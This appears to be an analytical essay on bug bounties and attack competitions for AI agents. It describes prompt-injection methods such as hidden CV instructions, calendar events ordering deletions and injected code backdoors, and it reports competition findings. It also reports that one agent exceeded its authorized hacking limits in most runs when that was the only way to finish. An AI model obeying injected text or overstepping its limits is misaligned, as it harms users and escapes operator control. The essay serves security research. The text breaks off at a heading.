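# Designing bug bounties and attack competitions for AI agents: what vulnerability economics shows

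## Bug bounties, attack competitions and exploit sales: the basics

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. An attack competition is a timed contest in which outsiders attack set targets for prizes. Software companies have run bounties for about thirty years, and economists and security researchers have measured how participants respond to money and rules. AI companies and government institutes now use both to find flaws in AI agents. It is still unclear how much of the software experience applies to agents, because their flaws differ in several ways from those in ordinary software.

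### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. When an agent goes wrong, it can send bad text to somebody or delete a file, while a chatbot can only produce the text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents also fetch material from many sources on their own and act on it with less oversight from the user. Attackers therefore have more places to reach them.

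Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it in content that the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a database record, so the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats this as the main difference between the two.

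*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a fairly harmless example. A job applicant adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to approve it for interview. A recruiter asks an AI system to score each CV against the job's requirements, and the software joins the recruiter's instruction and the CV into one prompt. The model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and nothing in that process marks the recruiter's sentence as an instruction and the applicant's as information. If the model follows the hidden text, the CV passes. If the system also has a tool for sending invitations, which makes it an agent, it then invites the applicant to interview, and the recruiter may see only a note that the candidate qualified.

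Competitions turn stories like this into scenarios, which are test situations that each have a task, tools, a place for the attack and a defined harmful outcome. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The participant controls part of a fake marketing email in the inbox. The harmful outcome is that the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The attack counts only if the assistant's final reply gives the user no sign of what happened.

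### The life of a bug report

For example, a participant might notice that changing the number at the end of an invoice's web address brings up another customer's invoice. The participant first checks the program's scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw it pays for, and then writes a report describing the steps and their effect.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal data to describe in some detail what happens next at the company. The report goes to triage, a review of whether it is valid, new and serious. Google's security engineers assess the quality of the report and the severity and impact of the flaw, and they pass any problems they find to the product teams. One report can lead to several bugs, though most lead to none. If the invoice flaw comes from a problem the program already knows about, the report is a duplicate.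 Programs commonly pay only the first finder, so a participant can do weeks of good work and earn nothing.

If the flaw is new, reviewers set the reward. Google, for example, publishes a table of maximum rewards based on the importance of the affected system and the type of flaw. Its reviewers then adjust the amount for factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. Meanwhile, a programmer adds a check that whoever requests an invoice owns it. Someone repeats the participant's steps to confirm that they no longer work, and the company closes the report.

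### Who buys flaws

The maker of the software is one of three possible buyers. It buys enough information to reproduce the flaw and remove it, and usually also the finder's silence until the fix is released.

An exploit broker is a firm that buys working attacks on software and resells them, usually to governments. Its customers want an attack that works reliably on real targets, so a description of the flaw is not enough. They also want the flaw to stay unrepaired, so the broker pays the seller to keep it secret from the software's maker. The main threat to the broker's investment is rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw, because that person may report it.

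Criminals may buy new attacks to make money, but stolen passwords or ready-made kits for exploiting old flaws are often enough. Old flaws remain useful because many victims are slow to install patches.

There is little evidence about the two rival buyers of agent flaws, criminals and brokers. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection, which is evidence of interest but not of a market with prices. Brokers may find agent attacks a poor purchase because a routine model update could break one even if nobody had reported it, but this is a guess based on how brokers work, and nobody has measured it.

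### A short history

Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, Mozilla began a program in 2004, and Google followed in 2010. Competitions developed over the same period, notably Pwn2Own, which from 2007 gave prizes for breaking into fully updated computers. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C. OpenAI opened a bug bounty in 2023, at first for conventional security flaws. In March 2026 it added a public program for safety problems, including attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's agent (OpenAI, 2026). By June, Anthropic listed a live bug bounty among its own tests for prompt injection. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed ran for three weeks on the platform of Gray Swan, a security company, and was sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with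 $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In early November OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty payout to $172,000 per finding, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### Two measures

Elasticity of supply is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in reward. Google raised its rewards in July 2024, and Wang and colleagues compared the months before and after. Reports of bugs that reviewers rated high or critical rose 55%, from 9.88 to 15.33 a month. The average reward paid for such a bug rose 230%, from about $2,292 to $7,558. The elasticity is 55 / 230, or 0.24.

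An elasticity below one means that reports grow more slowly than the reward. It also makes extra bugs expensive, because the company pays the higher reward even for bugs that people would have reported anyway. Based on these averages, Google's monthly bill for serious bugs rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, an increase of roughly $17,000 for each additional bug. The elasticity estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.58), and Wang and colleagues do not rule out that outside events explain part of the change.

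The attack success rate is successful attacks divided by attempts, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack in a chat and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The cleaned data contain 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Counting every chat as an attempt gives a rate of 3.2% (8,648 / 271,588), while counting only submissions gives 12.8%. Dziemian and colleagues use the first figure, but someone who compared one competition's rate per chat with another's rate per submission could find a fourfold difference that came only from how attempts were counted.

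A third convention is to report how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of tries. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen. If every attempt had the same independent 3.1% chance, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate is about half that, presumably because some scenarios are much harder than others and repeated attempts at those keep failing. So one can't reliably estimate the risk of repeated attacks from a single-attempt rate.

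These rates don't measure the attacker distribution, which is how often real adversaries use each kind of attack, on which targets and for what ends. Participants choose their own methods, and in this competition they could see the whole conversation before writing the attack, which real attackers usually can't.

### How agent flaws differ from software bugs

Unlike the invoice flaw, which works every time, an attack on an agent may succeed on one try and fail on the next with nothing changed, because a model's output varies from run to run. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested attacks with five different goals on a Claude model from October 2024. The average success rate was 57% on one try and 80% when they tried each attack 25 times. Many winning attacks in the Gray Swan competition also failed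 when the organizers reran them on the same model.

A reviewer may therefore be unable to settle whether a report is valid by following its steps once. A program needs a minimum success rate instead, and OpenAI requires that an injection attack work at least 50% of the time. This makes review manageable, but it will exclude some attacks that matter, because an attacker who can send a thousand emails doesn't need a 50% success rate. Most reward tables also grade a flaw by its impact without accounting for how often an attack succeeds.

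Agent attacks are also written in plain language. Finding the invoice flaw takes some knowledge of how websites work, and finding a serious browser flaw takes years of training, but almost anybody can write a paragraph addressed to an email assistant. Software evidence on who responds to higher rewards may therefore be a poor guide to agent programs. Wang and colleagues found that the increase at Google did not bring in more newcomers each month but did bring in a small group of very productive ones, which fits a market where skill is scarce. An agent program might attract many more amateurs, though the competition data suggest that doing well still takes considerable skill. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of those families were each written entirely by one participant.

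Duplicates are harder to identify when attacks are written in plain language. Google's reviewers call two bugs duplicates when they share an underlying cause, which in software they can usually trace to the faulty code. A prompt injection can't be traced to a faulty line in this way, and an attacker can reword the same trick indefinitely. The competition's organizers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, which is easy to automate but leaves every rewording in the count.

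An attack on an AI agent can affect more than one company. Transfer is the success of an attack on a model or scenario other than the one it was made for, and a universal attack is a template that works across many scenarios or models with small changes. Participants in the competition found both, including one template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Software has a comparable problem when many products share a faulty component, but the typical bounty report concerns one company's product, and that company can base the reward on its own likely losses. When an attack transfers, the first company to pay is buying information that its competitors need too, so it may pay less than the information is worth to everyone. A participant might also collect several rewards for the same text, which would raise the total paid. It is unclear which effect is larger.

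Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not by default pass reports on to other affected developers, so the finder has to file with each one. Most of the systems also ask only for the model's name, although developers need the version and access channel to find the problem. Whether a problem exists at all can depend on these details. VentureBeat reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model worked through a graphical interface without added safeguards.

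Finally, one patch seldom removes an agent flaw, which is perhaps the most important difference for a bounty. David C contrasts such flaws with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, so developers mostly retrain them to resist known attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing cycle of such retraining for the company's browser agent, and concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

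Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it harder to attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282, and the researchers retrained a copy of the model on each set. They then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the copy trained on the larger set and on 11 against the other copy. The researchers think this happened because the larger set consisted largely of rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they ran.

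In software, each repaired bug leaves attackers one fewer to find, at least until somebody writes new code, so a bounty program can reasonably count repairs as progress. For agents, the number of repairs could rise for years while the underlying weakness barely changes. The weakness can shrink, though. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, an attacker's chance of succeeding within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. These gains came with a new model generation, and it would be hard to credit them to any particular vulnerability report.

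Some reports do lead to a lasting repair, when the company changes what the agent can do. David C recommends putting most of the effort into such changes, using ordinary software to limit the agent's actions whatever the model produces. For example, a CV can't make the recruiter's agent send an invitation if the agent has no tool for sending them.

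## Choosing the kind of program, and what large competitions have found

A company that wants outsiders to attack its agent can offer a standing bounty, invite selected people to work under a confidentiality agreement, or hold a timed competition. Nobody appears to have tested the same agent with all three, so any comparison has to rely on how the programs work and on published results, nearly all of which come from competitions.

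### Bounty, invitation or competition

In a standing bounty, the company pays for each valid report, so the total cost depends on what people find. It also needs reviewers even in months when nobody sends anything useful. The advantage is that participants attack the product that customers use, with its real filters, permissions and connected accounts. For example, an email agent might be safe on its own but dangerous once a user connects a payment service. A bounty on the live product could reveal this, while a simulation would do so only if its designers had thought to include that connection. But in live testing, an injection on a public web page can hijack a stranger's agent as easily as the participant's test account. Reports normally go only to the company that runs the bounty.

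An invitation-only program reaches fewer people but can give them more access. Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI developers alongside its public one, and Kahn reports that some of them use models without guardrails, which a developer could hardly offer to the public. Gray Swan vets the participants, who sign nondisclosure agreements. An invitation-only program seems the natural choice for an unreleased or unusually dangerous model. But outsiders learn almost nothing about the prices or the findings, so they can't tell how well such programs work.

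In a competition, the organizer sets the prize pool in advance, and several companies and government bodies can share the cost. Participants usually attack simulations. These take work to build, but they let organizers test every model on the same scenarios, which a bounty on one product can't do. Sponsors and government institutes often receive the attacks afterwards. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a government body takes part because contest participants keep adapting to their targets as real attackers do, while a fixed set of known attacks goes out of date.

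A public competition is open to nearly anyone in principle, but far fewer people are useful participants. Earlier rules for Arena, Gray Swan's contest platform, required participants to be adults and barred participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the Arena community had grown to about 15,000 people and that the best participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. However, attacks on agents take more technical setup than attacks on chatbots, and Fredrikson thinks the number of people both able and willing to attack leading models has fallen. Gray Swan also uses the public Arena to find people for its private work, so a competition gives the company a list of good attackers as well.

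A company with one agent on the market will probably learn most from a standing bounty, because it needs to know how that agent fails in its actual setup. A competition is better for comparing models and for collecting many attacks in a few weeks.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest competition with detailed published results, which ran on the Arena from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for $171,800 in prizes. About 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and contributing developers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

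The scenarios covered four kinds of failure: leaking confidential information, pursuing goals that conflict with the agent's safety rules, producing forbidden content and taking forbidden actions. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant posed as one patient to try to get another's record. Other scenarios used indirect injection. In one of these, a calendar assistant looked up local events for its user, and the participant wrote one event's description to try to make the assistant delete everything in the user's calendar for 2025. The organizers released the scenarios in four weekly waves and hid the models' names.

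Software judged most attacks. For some scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call. For others, three language models evaluated the conversation and voted. Some used both methods. A participant who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to a stronger model, and then to a person at the UK institute.

This arrangement made it possible to run a contest with 1.8 million attempts, but it let some false successes through. In one scenario, participants had to get the agent to speak French, which its instructions forbade. One participant asked it to repeat, 100 times, a French word that closely resembles an English one, and the judge accepted the result. In another scenario, the agent had to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a participant persuaded it that the product was ten times as concentrated, so the price looked fair. Some of the 62,000 successes thus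 met the literal criteria but not their intent. When the organizers later picked attacks for a benchmark, they first applied a stricter judge.

Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) reported attack success rates per chat ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The five best participants tied at 924 different breaks each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had presumably broken every combination of model and scenario that counted for them. A contest with that result can still rank the models, but it can't show how many more breaks its best attackers could have found.

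The attacks stayed useful after the contest ended. The organizers chose 4,700 of them, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. One replayed attack per scenario made models fail in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Attacks made for the more resistant models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One universal attack, in which the participant only had to change the harmful request, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

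These models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. The more lasting finding is that larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest on agents, in late 2025, was smaller and covered only indirect injection. It offered $40,000, and 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues left four pilot scenarios out of the main results.

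Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, the exact harmful action they had to cause, and the tools the agent had used so far, but not the tools' full definitions. They did not know which model they were attacking. The organizers gave each participant a different set of false names for the models and in effect chose the default model at random, so that reputation would not draw everyone to the same target.

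Two judges checked most submissions. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included hiding the attack from the user. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

Under these rules, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requirement to hide the attack lowers these figures considerably, although an attack that the user learns about can still do lasting harm, such as deleting files. Gemini took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus's reply hid the attack in about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its 0.5% success rate implies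 that it took that action in roughly 2% of attempts.

Participants broke Gemini at least once in all 37 of the main scenarios and Opus in 13, about a third. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus, but a buyer who saw only those success rates would not know how many scenarios Opus failed in.

The contest also gives some evidence that simulations can mislead. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with specialized tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from transcripts of real coding sessions, which look more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, artificial scenarios make agents look more vulnerable than they are. The organizers also asked developers to switch off extra filters around their models, so the contest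 tested the models rather than the products customers buy.

#### Whether the attacks ran out

For every model, the total number of successes rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. This could mean that the supply of new attacks is endless, but a few good tricks, reworded and carried to new scenarios, could produce the same line. The organizers didn't repair the models during the contest, so a trick that worked in the first week still worked in the third. They removed only exact copies of attacks, so rewordings still counted, and they released new scenarios in waves. Some models' curves did steepen for a while, which Dziemian and colleagues link to participants finding a template and reusing it. Deciding how many of the successes are really different is a separate problem that the straight line can't settle.

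The 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. So the contest mostly measured what a few dozen skilled people could do in three weeks.

#### Which attacks transferred

After the contest, the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the rerun attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. This is probably because attacks on a well-trained model have to exploit something common to all models, while simpler tricks work on a weak one. But the Opus sample is small, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for others, which would make attacks seem to transfer better than they do.

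If the pattern holds, a success against the strongest model is worth more to everyone than several against weak ones. The largest family of near-identical attacks supports the same conclusion. Its 63 texts presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and a developer who learned of this attack early could have tested for it across many scenarios.

When the organizers reran winning attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Dziemian and colleagues judged each attack only once because repeating them all was impractical at this scale, though they would prefer several runs of each.

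### LLMail-Inject

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition tested defenses more than models. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated email assistant to which each participant could send one message. The attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the message, no defense caught it, and the assistant then sent an email with the right content to the right address. Participants knew which defenses they faced but couldn't see what the assistant wrote.

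The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 40 levels. Each combined an email task, one of two models and a defense. One defense marked the emails as data and added an instruction not to obey them. Three others tried to detect attacks with a trained classifier, a language model as judge, or a probe that checks the model's internal activity for signs that the model has drifted from its task. The hardest levels combined all the defenses.

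The 621 registered participants made 370,724 submissions, of which 3,018 (0.8%) succeeded. About 24,400 submissions made the assistant send exactly the right email, but the detectors caught about 21,400 (88%) of those. Submissions that the detectors caught had triggered the email tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those they missed, so making an attack less conspicuous also seems to have made it less effective.

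Because the organizers did not penalize repeated tries, defenses that stopped 88% of working attacks could still let through more than 12% of attackers. Teams that beat the classifier needed 89 submissions on average before their first success, and those that beat the language-model judge needed 506. Combining defenses clearly helped. On the most difficult email task, with the stronger model, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier when it was the only defense, and 17% beat all the defenses together.

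Hiding the output may have made the contest harder than a real attack. The winner, quoted in *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* from Microsoft's security response center (MSRC), pointed out that an attacker would test on their own accounts first. The Arena makes attacks easier than they are in real life, and most real attackers probably face a level of difficulty between the two.

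Microsoft then ran a second phase in March and April 2025, with improved detectors and a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. Only 306 of 90,916 submissions (0.3%) succeeded.

### What a success costs

Dividing each prize pool by the number of successes gives a rough price.

| | Prizes | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prize money per success | Prize money per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
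| LLMail-Inject, main phase | $10,000 | 621 | 370,724 | 3,018 | $3.31 | $16 |
| LLMail-Inject, second phase | $6,000 | 218 new, plus returning | 90,916 | 306 | $19.61 | unclear |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | about 1,800,000 | about 62,000 | $2.77 | $86 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $4.63 | $86 |

The matching $86 is probably a coincidence, and hardly anyone earned about that much. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 161 people shared the prizes, an average of about $1,067 each, and everyone else won nothing.

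These prices leave out most of what a contest costs: paying for the models, building and testing the scenarios, running the website and hearing appeals. Only the model cost is easy to estimate. The transfer experiments for the Agent Red Teaming Challenge cost on the order of $1,000. If that covered all 4,700 attacks on all 19 models, each run cost about one cent, and the challenge's 1.8 million attempts would have cost around $20,000. That is small compared with the prizes, though long conversations and the judging models would raise it. Staff time probably cost more than the models, but the organizers have not published that figure.

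The $7,558 that Google paid on average for a serious bug bought a separate problem in a real product. The $2.77 in prize money per successful attack didn't buy a flaw in the sense a software company would recognize, because many of the 62,000 successes are variations on one another. If one counts only whether somebody broke a given model in a given scenario, there were at most 968 things to find (22 models × 44 scenarios), and the prize money comes to about $177 for each. Neither $2.77 nor $177 is the right figure, and the large difference between them comes from the choice of unit.

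The second phase of LLMail-Inject may be the best guide to the price of a new attack, since the organizers blocked attacks they already had. The price per success was about six times as high as in the main phase. The defenses had also improved, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from blocking known attacks.

### Why the success rates don't line up

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a success rate of 12.7% overall and 27.1% for indirect injection. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, later the same year, had a success rate of 3.2%. Taken alone, the last two figures would suggest that indirect injection had become eight times harder within a year.

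That conclusion could rest mostly on a difference in how the rates were calculated. The 12.7% is a share of user sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in a session. Dividing the same 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. The two rates imply roughly 490,000 sessions, averaging between three and four attempts each. Nobody has published a per-attempt equivalent of the 27.1%, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 3.2% is real.

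Using attempts as the denominator everywhere would only partly solve the problem. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, an attempt could be a direct attack, and participants generally didn't have to hide it from a user. Each LLMail-Inject submission was a first try with no preview, so its 0.8% rate is comparable to the Arena's rate per chat, not the Arena's 12.8% rate per submission. Practice also distorts the rates, because a team that fails 500 times against one defense before finding text that works, then reuses that text against an easier defense, lowers the first defense's rate and raises the second's. Abdelnabi and colleagues avoid this by reporting what share of the teams that tried each level beat it.

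Comparisons between models in the same contest are much more reliable, because the rules and the judge are the same. In the Arena, most models also faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160 each.

### The rounds of 2026

Gray Swan now repeats the Arena regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, which keeps the test current but makes trends hard to interpret. If attack success rates fall between rounds, the models may have improved or the scenarios may have become harder. Keeping a few secret scenarios from round to round would help distinguish between these explanations.

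The largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2. Reflection describes it as a public bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and coordinates its tools. Like a competition, it has a deadline and a shared prize pool, but participants attack software much closer to what customers use, as in a bug bounty. Results don't appear to have been published by early December. Comparing them with the earlier rounds could show whether real harnesses stop attacks that beat the bare model.

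### Running a contest safely

A contest invites people to make agents misbehave, so the organizer has to contain the misbehavior. Gray Swan's main precaution is the sandbox, a closed test environment in which the agent's emails, files and websites are imitations. According to Kahn, the company attacks these environments itself and has third parties do the same, to see whether an agent could get out. It also monitors what agents do during the contest. Fredrikson's example of what could go wrong is an agent that finds an unknown software flaw and uses it to escape.

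That possibility is realistic. Gray Swan tested Beam on hacking exercises in which the agent had permission to attack only certain systems. Beam stayed within those limits in all five runs when it could finish the exercise that way, but went outside them in four of five runs when that was the only way to finish. Five runs is very few, and nobody was attacking Beam at the time. But if an agent may exceed its limits just to complete a task, organizers should plan for the chance that it will do so when participants are deliberately pushing it to.

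The Arena's rules also require a human participant to operate each agent being tested. If a participant ignores an agent that is doing things it shouldn't, Gray Swan bars them from that contest and future ones. As Kahn reports it, this rule covers the agents under attack. Participants may also want to use their own agents to write and send attacks, which the earlier Arena rules prevented by banning all automated tools, scripts and bots. An organizer who drops such a ban should extend the supervision rule to attacking agents, so that a named person operates each one and is responsible for what it does. Otherwise a participant could leave an attacking agent running overnight with only a sandbox to contain it.

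The organizer must also decide what to do with the attacks afterwards, and organizers have made very different choices. Microsoft published all 208,095 distinct texts from LLMail-Inject. Gray Swan gave the full data from the Agent Red Teaming Challenge to the developers that co-sponsored it. It was more careful with the data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Each partner developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the UK and US government institutes received the complete set. Gray Swan released to the public 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but failed on every closed model.

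Holding back the strong attacks protects people who use today's agents, but a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model and isn't a sponsor has to test it with attacks chosen because they are weak. Gray Swan can use the stronger ones. It trains its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from the Arena, and Reflection commissioned it to run Shade against Beam. A smaller developer could perhaps pay for a similar test without seeing the attacks.

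## Defining an attack that earns payment

Whatever kind of program a company runs, it has to tell participants in advance which attacks it will pay for. This is easy for the invoice flaw, since no customer should be able to read another's invoices. For an agent, the rule has to separate harmful actions that an attacker tricked it into from those caused by the model's ordinary mistakes.

### Writing the rule

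A company with an email assistant might write its rule like this. The target is the current version of the assistant, with default settings, connected to test accounts that the participant owns. The participant may email the account that plays the victim, but may not change its settings or type into its chat. The victim then asks the assistant to summarize the day's messages. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends any part of a marked document to an outside address without asking the victim first. The participant submits the email and a record of the conversation, and reviewers rerun the attack.

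Limiting what the participant controls keeps the attack realistic. An email that works only after the victim pastes it into the chat depends on unusual cooperation from the victim. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer assistant, normally pays nothing for flaws that depend on "extensive or unlikely user actions".

A limit on what the participant knows is easier to forget. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could build an attack around details such as the ID of a particular email. A real attacker would have to discover those details separately, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. A bounty could accept an attack that uses an email ID if the participant shows how an outsider would learn it.

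The harmful outcome needs the most careful wording, because a harmful action can look like ordinary work. The Arena's organizers chose actions close to the agent's task. For example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the attack makes it also add a backdoor. A rule against "unauthorized changes to the code" would be hard to apply here, because the user did ask for changes. A better rule would name a result that a reviewer can check, such as a stranger being able to log in.

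ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI requires any victim accounts in a participant's evidence to be the participant's own test accounts. Microsoft asks for the conversation ID and a description of the attacker's route, and the flaw must still work on the latest version. Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's mode, such as extended thinking, and the user's location, which can affect which laws apply.

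### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through web searches. They then sorted the 422 policy passages about AI by which flaws the vendors accepted or excluded. Two researchers independently classified 100 of the passages and agreed closely.

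About 40% of the vendors offered money for reports, and another 16% published rules for reporting flaws but paid nothing. Some gave only a contact address, and the researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

Vendors that mentioned a type of flaw mostly agreed on whether to accept it when it was described by its effect. All nine that listed unauthorized access to data accepted it, and all eight that listed authorization failures accepted those. Ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. Three accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules, and eight excluded them. Vendors split almost evenly on harmful or insecure output, with ten accepting it and twelve excluding it. Only one of seven accepted hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

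These numbers are small, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor makes a coding agent, and its policy didn't mention AI flaws, but the company fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run any code through the agent. Its general security rules presumably covered that outcome. A participant reading the policy couldn't have been sure of this, and might have tested another company's product instead.

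### Four current programs

The study ends in August 2025, when OpenAI still sent most reports about model behavior to a separate channel that paid nothing. Since then, OpenAI has opened its safety bounty and Google has started a separate program for AI flaws. The table compares the written scope of four large programs.

| | What it pays for | What it excludes | Where excluded reports can go |
|---|---|---|---|
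| OpenAI, safety bounty | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent at least 50% of the time; other agent actions with plausible and material harm | Jailbreaks; getting around content rules with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Occasional private programs on particular harms |
| Google, AI bounty | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive data without approval | Jailbreaks and other content problems; alignment problems | The feedback button in each product |
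| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Flaws with a demonstrated security impact on customers | Injections that affect only the attacker; leaks of the system prompt; content problems | Microsoft's security portal, under a separate label |
| Anthropic, main bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | An email address for model safety |

Google decides whether to pay for a prompt injection by what it does to a victim, not by the technique alone. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Longpre and colleagues explain the apparent conflict: Google accepts three of its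 four categories of prompt attack and sends the fourth, content violations, elsewhere.

Microsoft applies much the same test. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that the company looks at whether an injection can harm other users. In a November 2024 severity scale, Microsoft rated an injection critical if it could steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without a click from the victim, and important if the victim had to click something. An injection that only changed the model's output counted as a content problem.

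Anthropic's main bounty focuses on conventional security and excludes issues with "model content and responses". That exclusion may not cover a hijacked agent that sends a private file to a stranger, because the harm comes from the agent's action. Anthropic has also used a live bounty to test for prompt injection. It has run invitation-only programs for jailbreaks, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one from May 2025 that tested the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4.

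OpenAI is the only one of the four known to set a numerical reliability threshold. It may also pay case by case for other flaws, including ones nobody anticipated, if they give a direct path to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, participants could at launch earn up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue if their report recommended remedies.

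### The case for excluding jailbreaks, and some objections
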